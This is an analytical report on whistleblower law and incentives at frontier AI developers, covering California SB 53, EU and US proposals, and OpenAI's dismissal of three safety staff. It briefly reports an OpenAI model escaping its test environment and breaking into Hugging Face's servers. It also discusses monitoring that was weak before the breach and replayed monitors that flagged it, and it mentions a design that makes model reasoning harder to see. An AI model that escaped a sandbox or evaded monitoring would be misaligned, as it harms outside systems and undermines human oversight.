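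The danger must also be very large. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the law, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property. The incident must involve a model that does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
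- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human supervision
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Sayidali and colleagues describe a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suppose an employee had warned the attorney general beforehand that the test environment was too weak. If OpenAI's published framework required a stronger one, the company was breaking the law, and SB 53 would have protected any employee who reported it. If the framework allowed the weaker one, SB 53 would have protected only employees who were responsible for that kind of risk and had reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe, so someone who expected a serious break-in costing $20 million would have had no protection.

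The law protects covered employees who report a danger they have reasonable cause to believe exists, even if their prediction turns out to be wrong. They can also report a company for breaching its framework, which can happen long before anyone is hurt. San Francisco Public Press described these protections too narrowly when it reported that the law protects staff only once harm has happened, except when they accurately predict a catastrophe. Most of the definition of a critical safety incident requires harm, but the law uses that definition to decide who is covered, not what they may report.

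### The anonymous channel and the burden of proof

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must give the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation and what it has done. It must also share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it doesn't share a report with any officer or director whom that report accuses of wrongdoing. On paper, these duties do more to address the belief that speaking up is futile than the Public Interest Disclosure Act, which doesn't require employers to respond to concerns.

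AIWI points out that OpenAI's policy does not mention monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors, though the company may be providing both. AIWI also notes that OpenAI lets all its staff use the anonymous line, a wider group than the law requires.

A company may be able to work out who made an anonymous report, since only a few people may know about the problem. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law does not forbid companies from trying. It also notes that a covered employee can use the channel in "good faith", but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" to believe the danger exists. Someone with an honest but weakly supported worry could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no legal claim if the company retaliated.

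If a case reaches court, the employee has to show that speaking up probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. Under this rule, the nurse who warned about staffing and was late six times would only have to show that her warning probably contributed to her dismissal, and the hospital would have to prove that it would have dismissed her for lateness alone.

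A court can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, if there is reasonable cause to believe it broke the law. The judge must consider whether denying the order would frighten other staff, and an appeal does not suspend the order.

### The $10,000 penalty

A company that breaks SB 53's rules on safety frameworks faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For retaliation, the state can impose only the $10,000 maximum already in California's labour code, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a company at the law's threshold of $500 million a year.

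The cost of losing a lawsuit matters more for an employer. SB 53 lets courts award legal fees but does not spell out back pay or punitive damages. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) expects further litigation over what people can recover and notes that California employees can still sue under the older, court-made rule against dismissals that violate public policy. Johnson and colleagues linked that kind of rule, which can bring punitive damages, to fewer serious injuries. The older rule may therefore be worth more than the new law to an engineer fired after a warning, but it is uncertain whether a court would apply it to a warning about a risk that broke no law.

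### Critics and supporters

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and all employees. An expert group appointed by the governor had also recommended wide coverage in June 2025. Dozens of lines of the bill changed between 2 and 5 September, after talks with industry. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, told San Francisco Public Press that the reporting threshold requires an employee "to have a crystal ball". The Institute for Law & AI notes that the wording implies a risk of 49 deaths is not bad enough to report, and that dangers spread over many separate incidents may not count, however many people they kill.

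Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He argued that wide protection would let too many people use it unfairly and that companies have a real interest in protecting trade secrets. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called it bold because it protects reports about practices that may be legal. But California already does this for health care, where a nurse who thinks one patient is in danger has broader protection than an AI engineer who thinks 40 people are. The state's health and safety code protects employees, contractors and even patients who report suspected unsafe care, with no minimum number of deaths.

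The trade-secrets argument is weaker than Gandhi suggests, because SB 53 protects only reports made within the company or to officials, and it exempts employees' reports from public-records requests. If more staff could report to the attorney general, the main drawback would be that officials would have more reports to read, some of them mistaken.

New York's frontier AI law, signed in December 2025, relies on an existing state law to protect whistleblowers. That law protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of deaths, and covers contractors.

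The narrow coverage may matter less than what officials do with a report. The attorney general has no clear duty to intervene when a danger breaks no law. The state's emergency office, which receives companies' own incident reports, has no clear power to make them change anything. So a warning about a lawful but reckless release could reach the right official without leading to any action.

The public cannot yet know how often staff have used SB 53, because the attorney general does not have to start publishing anonymised annual figures until 1 January 2027. A former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, is suing the company in a California court, alleging that it fired him for raising safety concerns about its Grok model (Beeble's *Inside the legal loophole that lets tech giants silence safety whistleblowers*). It is unclear whether his case relies on SB 53.

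### European rules

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects far more people than SB 53 does. The appendix to OpenAI's policy lists former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders, volunteers and people who help someone report among those it protects.

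The directive also protects people who disclose a problem to the public, including through the press, but only if they reported it and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger, that reporting to the authorities would expose them to retaliation, or that someone would destroy the evidence. Bolsin, who had raised his concerns for years at Bristol, would have had a strong case under the first condition.

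The report must concern a breach of EU law, but this can cover safety concerns because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A Code of Practice explains how they can comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security (METR (2026)). An engineer who thinks the company skipped a proper risk assessment can therefore report this as a possible breach, without estimating how many people might die.

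The EU's AI Office enforces these rules, and in November 2025 it opened an online tool through which insiders can report anonymously. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models were due to begin in August 2026. Unlike California's attorney general, the Office can therefore act on the dangers described in the reports it receives. The main limit is geographic, because most people who train frontier models work in the United States or Britain, and OpenAI applies its European terms only in member states where it has at least 50 employees. Google DeepMind's London staff are covered by the UK Act instead.

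### Proposals in Congress

No federal law specifically protects whistleblowers at AI developers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security.

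| | SB 53, covered employees | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Danger that breaks no law | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | "Substantial and specific", with no minimum |
| Contractors | Not protected | Protected |
| Outside recipients | Attorney general, federal authorities | Attorney general, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
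| Press | Not protected | Not protected |
| What a worker can win | Court order and legal fees, with damages unclear | Job back, double back pay, damages |
| Fine for the company | Up to $10,000 | None |

The bill would also stop companies from enforcing confidentiality agreements against people who make protected disclosures, and from forcing disputes into private arbitration. An exit agreement like OpenAI's could no longer keep a former employee from going to a regulator, but it could still put their equity at risk. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis from AIWI, which supports the bill, note that the bill does not mention equity and that courts have not settled how to treat unvested shares. For a senior researcher, those shares may be worth far more than double back pay.

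Gitau and colleagues' most serious objection is to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which describes an employer's handling of a danger. An employee might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. The Countess of Chester Hospital commissioned outside reviews before it called the police, and could have cited them in the same way. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase. They also want it to protect staff of the outside organisations that test models, to cover visa status, and to fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for retaliation, which would be up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue.

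The bill went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee, and 22 groups wrote to its chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a release from Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the defence bill. Congress has to pass that bill every year, so Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the protections their best chance of a vote.

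Another proposal, the 2026 draft Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower terms but might override state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If it displaced SB 53, staff in California could lose the anonymous channel, the monthly updates and the quarterly reports to directors. In July 2026, members of both parties introduced part of the package separately as the FRONTIER Act (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). A revised version of that bill was one of three main proposals on frontier AI in Congress in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None of the three was law, and none would override stronger state laws.

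## What has happened to people who raised safety concerns at AI developers?

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff who had spent September warning in public about the dangers of AI. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, while they say the company punished them for putting safety first. A former xAI engineer has gone to court, claiming xAI fired him for similar reasons. Many other people at OpenAI and Anthropic also criticised the industry in public in September, and most seem to have kept their jobs.

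In a less publicised case that may matter more, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about weak monitoring months before a serious accident, and the executives told them that testing had to move fast.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were researchers, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the two researchers had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July breach, in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent non-profit OpenAI had brought in to audit the incident. Balesni also worked on the company's commitments to keep its models open to monitoring, so that people can follow what a model is doing and why.

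All three had been outspoken. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026) quotes their posts on X. On 10 September, Balesni put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%. The next day, Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" but very happy to be allowed to say so, and within three weeks he had lost his job.

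OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told reporters that it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), but gave no specific reasons. Each researcher has said why they think they lost their job.

| | Reason, by their own account | Their answer |
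|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, which he was told in person and not in writing | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | The company gave her access for recruiting, and IT never acted on her request to remove it |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | He took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material |

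On 8 October the three fired researchers published a four-page letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) lists the recipients as the board's safety committee, the internal safety advisory group and an advisory council on the company's mission. Under company policy, OpenAI's compliance team can pass a safety concern to the first two. The public letter let the researchers reach both bodies without the team's approval, but they published it only after losing their jobs.

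In the letter, they denied leaking to the press or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. They said the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals was making former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked the company to ensure its models could still be monitored and to honour its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify reducing or ending METR's access.

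OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. It said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not link the dismissals to METR, which conflicts with what Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him.

Neither side's account is complete. OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to publish personnel findings, so its silence on the details proves little, but nobody outside the company can test its accusation. In Forlini's report, Wang explains why she still had access to the executive's email, but not whether she opened it after she stopped needing it for recruiting.

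### The phones

Three weeks after the dismissals, The Wall Street Journal published more details of the investigation, summarised in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). In early September The Information had published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model with a design said to improve performance while making the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team found that some of them had been exchanging disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

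OpenAI had reason to worry about security, because weeks earlier the authorities had arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. A company that has just found a possible spy will look hard at any employee's secret conversations with outsiders.

The disappearing messages do not settle the dispute, however. Someone leaking a model's design would want them to vanish, but so would someone who feared that the company might one day read ordinary complaints about it. Neither the three nor OpenAI can now use the deleted messages to support their case.

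Reports have also differed on who allegedly received the material. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) summarises the Journal's first report, which described the alleged recipient as an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak understood this to be METR, which OpenAI had invited in. The later report named Greenblatt, whom nobody has described as working on the audit. Judging the case fairly would require knowing which happened, because sending material to an auditor the company chose is very different from sending it to a friend at another organisation.

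The phone checks affect people who have never leaked anything. An anonymous reporting line or an outside advice service protects a worried engineer only if the employer cannot find out that they used it. In Winkler County, the sheriff identified the two nurses by searching their work computers. OpenAI staff now have reason to think the company may ask to see their own phones. They can refuse, but few would expect to keep their jobs if they did.

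### The letter from Congress

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They called the three people OpenAI had fired "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). Their 11 sets of questions included what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to dismiss them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted the company to keep its pause on training and testing its most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

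The lawmakers set a deadline of 13 November, but no reply seems to have become public by early December. Members of Congress cannot compel an answer by letter, since only a committee with subpoena power can do so.

In August, Representative Casar had already led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent security lapses. Both companies sent some information, but *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) complains that neither was as open as the members had asked. The October letter also complains that OpenAI's reply of 31 August did not mention that its own staff had warned executives beforehand.

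### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The lawmakers took this story from The New York Times. Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time.

If that account is right, it is the closest parallel at an AI developer to the hospital cases. The two employees knew about the hazard, told people with the power to fix it and got a reply, but OpenAI did not do what they asked, or did not do it in time. NHS staff faced the same action gap. Nobody has alleged that OpenAI punished the two employees, so a law against retaliation would not have helped them.

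The executives' reported answer was at least honest about the trade-off. They decided that the schedule mattered more, but unlike the managers at Stafford, they did not dispute the hazard or attack the people who described it. They apparently understood the warning, which makes it harder to blame a failure of communication.

Later evidence suggests that better monitoring might have helped. On the day the lawmakers wrote, OpenAI said that it had replayed the events leading to the breach through its new monitors, and that they had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead, which is enough time for a person to stop a test. But the engineers who built the new monitors already knew what had gone wrong, which makes a failure much easier to catch. The replay also doesn't show how often the monitors would raise false alarms. If they flagged hundreds of harmless tests a day, staff might have overlooked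 the warning about the breach.

It is also unclear how closely the employees' warning matched the eventual failure. Executives at a frontier developer probably hear many warnings, and most of them do not come true within a few months. After an accident, people can nearly always find someone who predicted something like it. To judge how well OpenAI handles warnings, an outsider would need to see all of them, including those it acted on and those that turned out to be wrong.

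### The xAI lawsuit

In June 2026 Devin Kim sued xAI and SpaceX, alleging that xAI fired him for raising concerns about its chatbot, Grok. iTech Post's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Allegedly Being Fired* (2026) reports his claim that he repeatedly warned the company's leaders and argued for stronger safeguards. His concerns reportedly included misinformation, bias, security weaknesses and dangerous outputs. According to Reuters, he was due to discuss some of them internally when his employment ended.

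No court has tested these allegations, and xAI had not answered them in detail when the suit was reported. The timing would help Kim if it holds up, because a dismissal shortly before a planned discussion is easier to connect with his concerns than one six months after it. But if managers had already decided to let him go, the timing would be a coincidence, and only their messages from the weeks before would show it.

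Kim's complaints also differ from those California's new law was written to cover. Bias and misinformation can do real harm, but it would be hard to argue that either is likely to kill more than 50 people in one incident. Unless some of his warnings concerned a much larger danger or a breach of the law, he will probably depend on California's older protections.

### Critics who stayed and critics who left

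In the month before the dismissals, employees of several leading AI companies warned with unusual frankness in public that the technology could be catastrophic, and some said it could wipe out humanity. Korbak's post about being allowed to complain was part of a discussion of why staff at OpenAI and Anthropic felt so free to do so.

The largest example is an open letter about the ability to control the pace of AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi counts 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier developers. A company could not dismiss that many people without crippling itself, so each of them took a much smaller risk than someone who objects alone. Bolsin would have faced much less risk at Bristol if every anaesthetist in the country had signed his letter.

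But OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development of the most advanced models, so staff who say that AI is dangerous are often agreeing with their employer. Companies find it harder to tolerate dissent about a specific decision they have already made, such as adopting a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to follow. The Journal reported that the three had campaigned inside OpenAI for models whose workings people can inspect. Their posts about extinction might have had no consequences for them if they had not also been arguing about that, or talking to the people who check it.

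Other critics resigned. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gaming with our lives" by racing to build more powerful models. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his departure in an essay for The Atlantic in early October. In passages quoted in *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (LampLighter, 2026), he described former colleagues who "work hard, and try to make good choices" at a company that sprints from launch to launch. He thought AI companies should operate more like nuclear power plants, with backup systems and slow, careful planning, so that one human mistake cannot cause a disaster.

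Robinson's complaint resembles both the answer that executives reportedly gave the two employees, that the models had to ship on time, and the Bristol panel's view that well-meaning people had produced the failure. His essay is also a sign of some progress, because under OpenAI's old exit terms, publishing it could have cost him shares he had already earned.

A resignation shows that someone with inside knowledge thought they could do more good, or at least have a clearer conscience, outside the company. It does not show that the company retaliated, and neither man is reported to have said that his employer punished him. Each departure also removes a person who might have spotted the next problem.

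### What these cases can show

All these cases became known because a journalist heard about them, someone went to court or the person chose to go public. As with lists of famous whistleblowers in other industries, nobody can use them to estimate how common any outcome is. The news does not cover an engineer whose manager quietly moves them to a duller project, or one whose concern is fixed within days.

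All three people dismissed by OpenAI were outspoken, but this may be very weak evidence of punishment, because the company was not choosing at random. Suppose that 5% of a company's staff criticise its safety record in public. If the company dismissed three people at random, the chance that all three would be critics is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. But OpenAI was looking for whoever had told outsiders about a model's design, and it would naturally start with people who talk to outside safety researchers. If 80% of that group are public critics, the chance rises to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about one in two. However, a company that wanted to get rid of its critics might begin its search in the same place.

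A better test is to compare the three with colleagues who broke the same rules. For example, would OpenAI have dismissed a salesperson for exchanging disappearing messages with a contact at another company? The lawmakers asked whether OpenAI had fired other people who raised concerns, but it would be more useful to know whether anyone else had mishandled information and kept their job.

The three dismissed OpenAI researchers wrote in their letter that, until the week they were dismissed, they had worked in ways that were "an integral part of working at OpenAI". If most people who dealt with METR did the same, punishing three of them makes little sense. This reasoning is much like the substitution test in just-culture policies. OpenAI also accused Leopold Aschenbrenner, another researcher it dismissed in 2024, of a leak. He said that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with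 three outside researchers. The company may enforce a strict rule consistently, or it may enforce it mainly against people who worry about safety.

The law might not settle why OpenAI dismissed the three. Their messages to METR or Greenblatt would probably not count as protected reports under SB 53, whatever the reason for the dismissals. They would have a better case if they had told a manager that OpenAI was breaking its own safety framework. Even then, OpenAI could try to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

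| Question | Useful evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the three share confidential information? | Whatever survives of what they sent | OpenAI, the three and the recipients |
| Did others break the same rules and keep their jobs? | Past investigations of staff outside the safety teams | OpenAI |
| Did their criticism play a part? | Managers' messages before the decision | OpenAI |
| Are colleagues now more afraid to speak? | An anonymous staff survey from before and after | OpenAI, if it ran one |

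*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) presents the dismissals as evidence that self-regulation is dangerous. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and is not neutral, but part of the argument holds even if OpenAI is right about every fact. OpenAI's own security team investigated, its managers decided, and the company kept the evidence. The executives at the Countess of Chester had at least commissioned outside reviews, even if they chose the reviewers and the questions. An independent investigator could clear OpenAI as easily as find against it, and the remaining staff would have more reason to trust either finding than the company's word.

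Kim's lawsuit may bring xAI's records of his dismissal into the open, unless the two sides settle first.

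## Where do incentives at AI developers differ from those in hospitals?

Unlike most nurses, many researchers at AI developers can afford to lose their jobs. But they are worse placed in other ways, because their companies are racing one another, the evidence for a warning is often a trade secret, and no inspector checks how the company responded. Fear probably silences fewer of them than it does hospital staff, but the belief that speaking up is futile could be just as common. No AI developer publishes a staff survey like the NHS's, so most of the evidence comes from other industries and from recent events at OpenAI and Anthropic.

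### Pay in company shares

A nurse's salary stays the same whether or not the hospital's reputation suffers. At OpenAI, stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal. Suppose an engineer there holds $3 million in shares and expects another $1.5 million a year. A public warning that cut the company's value by 2% would cost the engineer $60,000, while dismissal would cost $1.5 million for every year they would otherwise have stayed. Most of the financial pressure to keep quiet therefore comes from shares the employee has not yet earned.

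The share price matters more for how colleagues react, because a warning that lowers it costs all of them money. Co-workers in the Francis survey were more likely to praise people who raised concerns than to victimise them, but nurses lose no money when a colleague's complaint gets the ward more staff. Nobody has measured whether colleagues at AI developers are less friendly to dissenters than hospital co-workers are.

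Companies in other industries may have used stock options to keep staff quiet. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, found that companies granted ordinary staff more options while misreporting their finances than in other years. The study covered 663 companies, and those without a whistleblower had granted 78% more options than those with one, according to Fortune (2017).

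*Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, a reply from the University of California, Berkeley, calls this evidence "largely circumstantial". Options are also more sensitive to bad news than shares. If someone has an option to buy a $100 share for $90, a 10% fall in the share price wipes out the whole gain, while the owner of a share loses a tenth. OpenAI has paid staff in stock units, which behave more like shares. Shareholders may even have a reason to report fraud, because stopping it early protects the company's long-run value. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* presents this argument alongside contrary research.

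Money can also encourage people to speak up. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* that when appeal-court rulings raised the rewards under the False Claims Act, whistleblowers filed more suits and the government joined a larger share of them. Nobody pays a reward for warning that an AI model is dangerous, so nearly all the financial incentives at an AI developer encourage people to stay silent.

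The company also has a lot of control over when staff can sell their shares, because most sales happen in rounds it arranges.

| OpenAI share sale | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Up to $1.6 billion | $10 million cap per person; current staff come before former staff if too many want to sell |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $30 million cap per person; shares held for at least two years |
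| August 2026 | About $7 billion | OpenAI buys the shares itself, at a valuation of $852 billion |

The terms come from Fortune (2024), The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* and Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. Someone who has left on bad terms still needs the company's goodwill to sell their shares, which helps to explain why OpenAI's old exit agreements were so effective. A stock-market listing would reduce that dependence, because former staff could eventually sell to anyone. Anthropic filed for a listing in October 2026.

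### Wealth and rival offers

Staff who have already sold shares are much freer to speak. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that when unemployment benefits rose sharply, making job loss less costly, workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator then found more violations, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely.

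Wealth should do the same for a researcher, on a far larger scale. About 75 people sold the maximum of $30 million in shares in OpenAI's October 2025 sale, and the more than 500 other sellers must have averaged about $8 million each. But OpenAI had roughly 4,000 employees that year, so most sold nothing, and the two-year rule would have barred recent hires from selling. A junior engineer in their first year may have expensive rent, no savings and a large award still to come. If that engineer also needs a visa tied to the job, speaking up is at least as frightening as it is for a nurse.

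Fraud whistleblowers in other industries show a similar divide by rank. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* (Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos) followed people who had sued under the False Claims Act. More than a third of the allegations described a firing, and 21% described no retaliation. Up to ten years later, whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3–8.6% lower than those of similar colleagues, based on estimates from the neighbourhoods where people lived. The loss fell mostly on rank-and-file staff, and managers seemed to escape it. Among 89 whistleblowers with online career profiles, 52% moved to a job at least as good as the old one, but 35% had to change industry.

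Demand for AI researchers is exceptionally strong. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that three members of the founding team at the AI start-up Thinking Machines left to rejoin OpenAI in January 2026, and at least two colleagues followed that week. Thinking Machines reportedly told staff that it had fired one of the three for "unethical conduct". OpenAI announced the hire the same day and dismissed the concerns in a memo to its staff. An NHS trust would be unlikely to treat concerns from a doctor's last employer so lightly.

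Doctors depend on a small number of employers, and Francis noted that the NHS can act as a monopoly. AI researchers have more choice, but less than their pay offers suggest. Kahn and Goldman report that smaller companies may struggle to get enough chips for advanced research. Someone who wants to study the safety of the most capable models therefore has only a few possible employers, all of which want staff who can keep secrets. A researcher dismissed for an alleged leak may find well-paid work elsewhere but be unable to continue that research.

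Employees at AI developers can also leave together, which nurses on one ward can seldom do without abandoning patients. The threat of a group departure would matter to a company that depends on a few dozen specialists. But the Thinking Machines group seems to have left mainly for money, and no comparable group has left over a single safety decision.

AI developers hire people for their concern about safety, which hospitals rarely need to do. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic for its reputation on safety and resigned within the year. According to The State of AI, he told the Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. Such staff are probably quicker to speak up and to complain in public, where many have a following. They are also quicker to leave, and when they do, the company has fewer people who would object next time.

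### Competition over release dates

In a July 2026 memo seen by WIRED, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the company was training models far more often, which had shortened the time between releases. Shorter cycles leave less time to investigate a concern before launch. When two employees reportedly warned OpenAI executives about weak monitoring, the executives cited the schedule as their reason for continuing.

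Hospitals also work under pressure to hit targets, and waiting-time targets drove much of the misconduct at Stafford. Many American hospitals are businesses. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that some of the health-care fraud cases the US government won or settled in fiscal 2025 involved unnecessary or substandard care. Managers at the Countess of Chester were protecting the hospital's reputation, which doesn't require a profit motive.

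AI executives can argue that if their company delays a release, a less careful competitor will get ahead and everyone will be in more danger. A ward manager can't make a similar argument, because closing an unsafe ward for a month doesn't give a rival hospital the power to harm its patients. An engineer who objects to a release then has to show that it is risky and also that waiting would not make things worse. The second depends on rivals' plans, which the engineer can't check. Executives may sincerely believe the argument, and it could be right in some cases, but they can use it against almost any objection to a release.

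AI companies' own plans suggest that they face real competitive pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down alone, and read it as saying that the company would lose to its rivals unless it achieved AI that improves itself. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. OpenAI also slowed a model in August after finding that its hacking abilities had reached a level OpenAI calls critical. So competition does not rule out a delay, at least when a company's leaders want one.

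### Secrecy and security

A nurse can describe a dangerous ward without revealing anything a competitor could use. She has to protect patients' names, but she can report that two nurses cover 28 beds without identifying anyone. At an AI developer, the evidence of a hazard may itself be secret or dangerous to share. An engineer who warns that a new design hides the model's reasoning has to describe the design, and one who explains how a model helped with a weapon may be giving instructions to anyone who reads the warning.

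AI developers have better reasons than hospitals to restrict what staff tell outsiders. They can also punish someone for criticism by citing a breach of confidentiality, and outsiders cannot easily tell when this has happened. The NHS has had a milder form of this problem, which is why Francis wanted chief executives to check every confidentiality clause in a settlement.

Secrecy is a good reason not to take safety concerns to the press, but a weak reason not to take them to a regulator that can keep the information private. The briefing *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* argues that lawmakers can protect whistleblowers without exposing trade secrets, and SB 53 does roughly this by protecting only reports made to officials or within the company. The regulator would need secure systems and staff who can understand the evidence, and few regulators have both.

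Listing on the stock market creates some pressure towards openness. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its main risks and can face legal claims if it misleads investors. An employee who knows that a filing plays down a hazard may be able to report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays rewards. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays down the danger of AI quite a lot, though he does not accuse it of breaking the law. But the Commission's job is to protect investors, so it has little reason to act on a danger that threatens only people who aren't shareholders. American fraud law similarly fails to cover the danger of an understaffed hospital ward.

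### No licence and no inspector

British doctors and nurses need a licence to practise, and the bodies that issue it expect them to raise concerns about patient safety. AI engineers have no licence and no professional duty to report. A nurse can tell an angry consultant that she had to say something, but an engineer who raises a concern can't use that defence.

Engineers at AI developers can't cite a professional duty when they speak up, but this probably matters less than it seems. Doctors and nurses at Bristol and Stafford had such duties, and many of them stayed silent or gave up. Denmark made reporting compulsory and still received reports of only a fraction of incidents. A licence also gives a hostile employer a way to retaliate. Staff told Robert Francis that managers had referred them to their professional regulator after they spoke up, and AI engineers have no such regulator.

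The lack of shared professional standards is a bigger obstacle for dissenters at AI developers. Bolsin could compare Bristol with the Brompton, and the inquiry could compare Bristol's death rate with those of similar units. An AI engineer who thinks the testing was inadequate usually has only the company's own framework to judge it by, and the company can rewrite that framework.

Hospitals also answer to outsiders who can impose a speaking-up system. The standard NHS contract made guardians compulsory in every trust, and the Care Quality Commission can ask staff whether the system works. Inspection can still fail, as it did when the regulator at the time of Stafford relied on what trusts said about themselves. But no American body has comparable power over AI developers, and California's attorney general mostly waits for reports. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic intends to let outside evaluators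 work inside the company, but this is a voluntary step.

Anthropic has built a partial substitute into its own structure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. Anthropic must also balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI. In principle, a worried employee could find directors who have less reason than most to protect the share price. Employees will also hold a class of stock that can vote on a few matters, which NHS staff have never had. But the founders will control 50.1% of the ordinary vote, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting them overrule the trust with the employees' support. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

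### Harm that has not happened yet

A hospital whistleblower can often point to an injured patient, while many warnings at AI developers concern harm that might happen. A sensible warning about an unlikely event usually looks wrong afterwards. If an engineer objects to ten releases, and each really has a 5% chance of causing a serious incident, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of them will. The engineer judged every risk correctly, but more often than not will get a reputation for raising false alarms.

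Under Martha's Rule, the reviewing team usually knows within hours whether the patient was deteriorating. This quick feedback lets hospitals learn whose concerns to trust and where to set the threshold for acting on them. AI developers get little such feedback about their rarest and worst risks.

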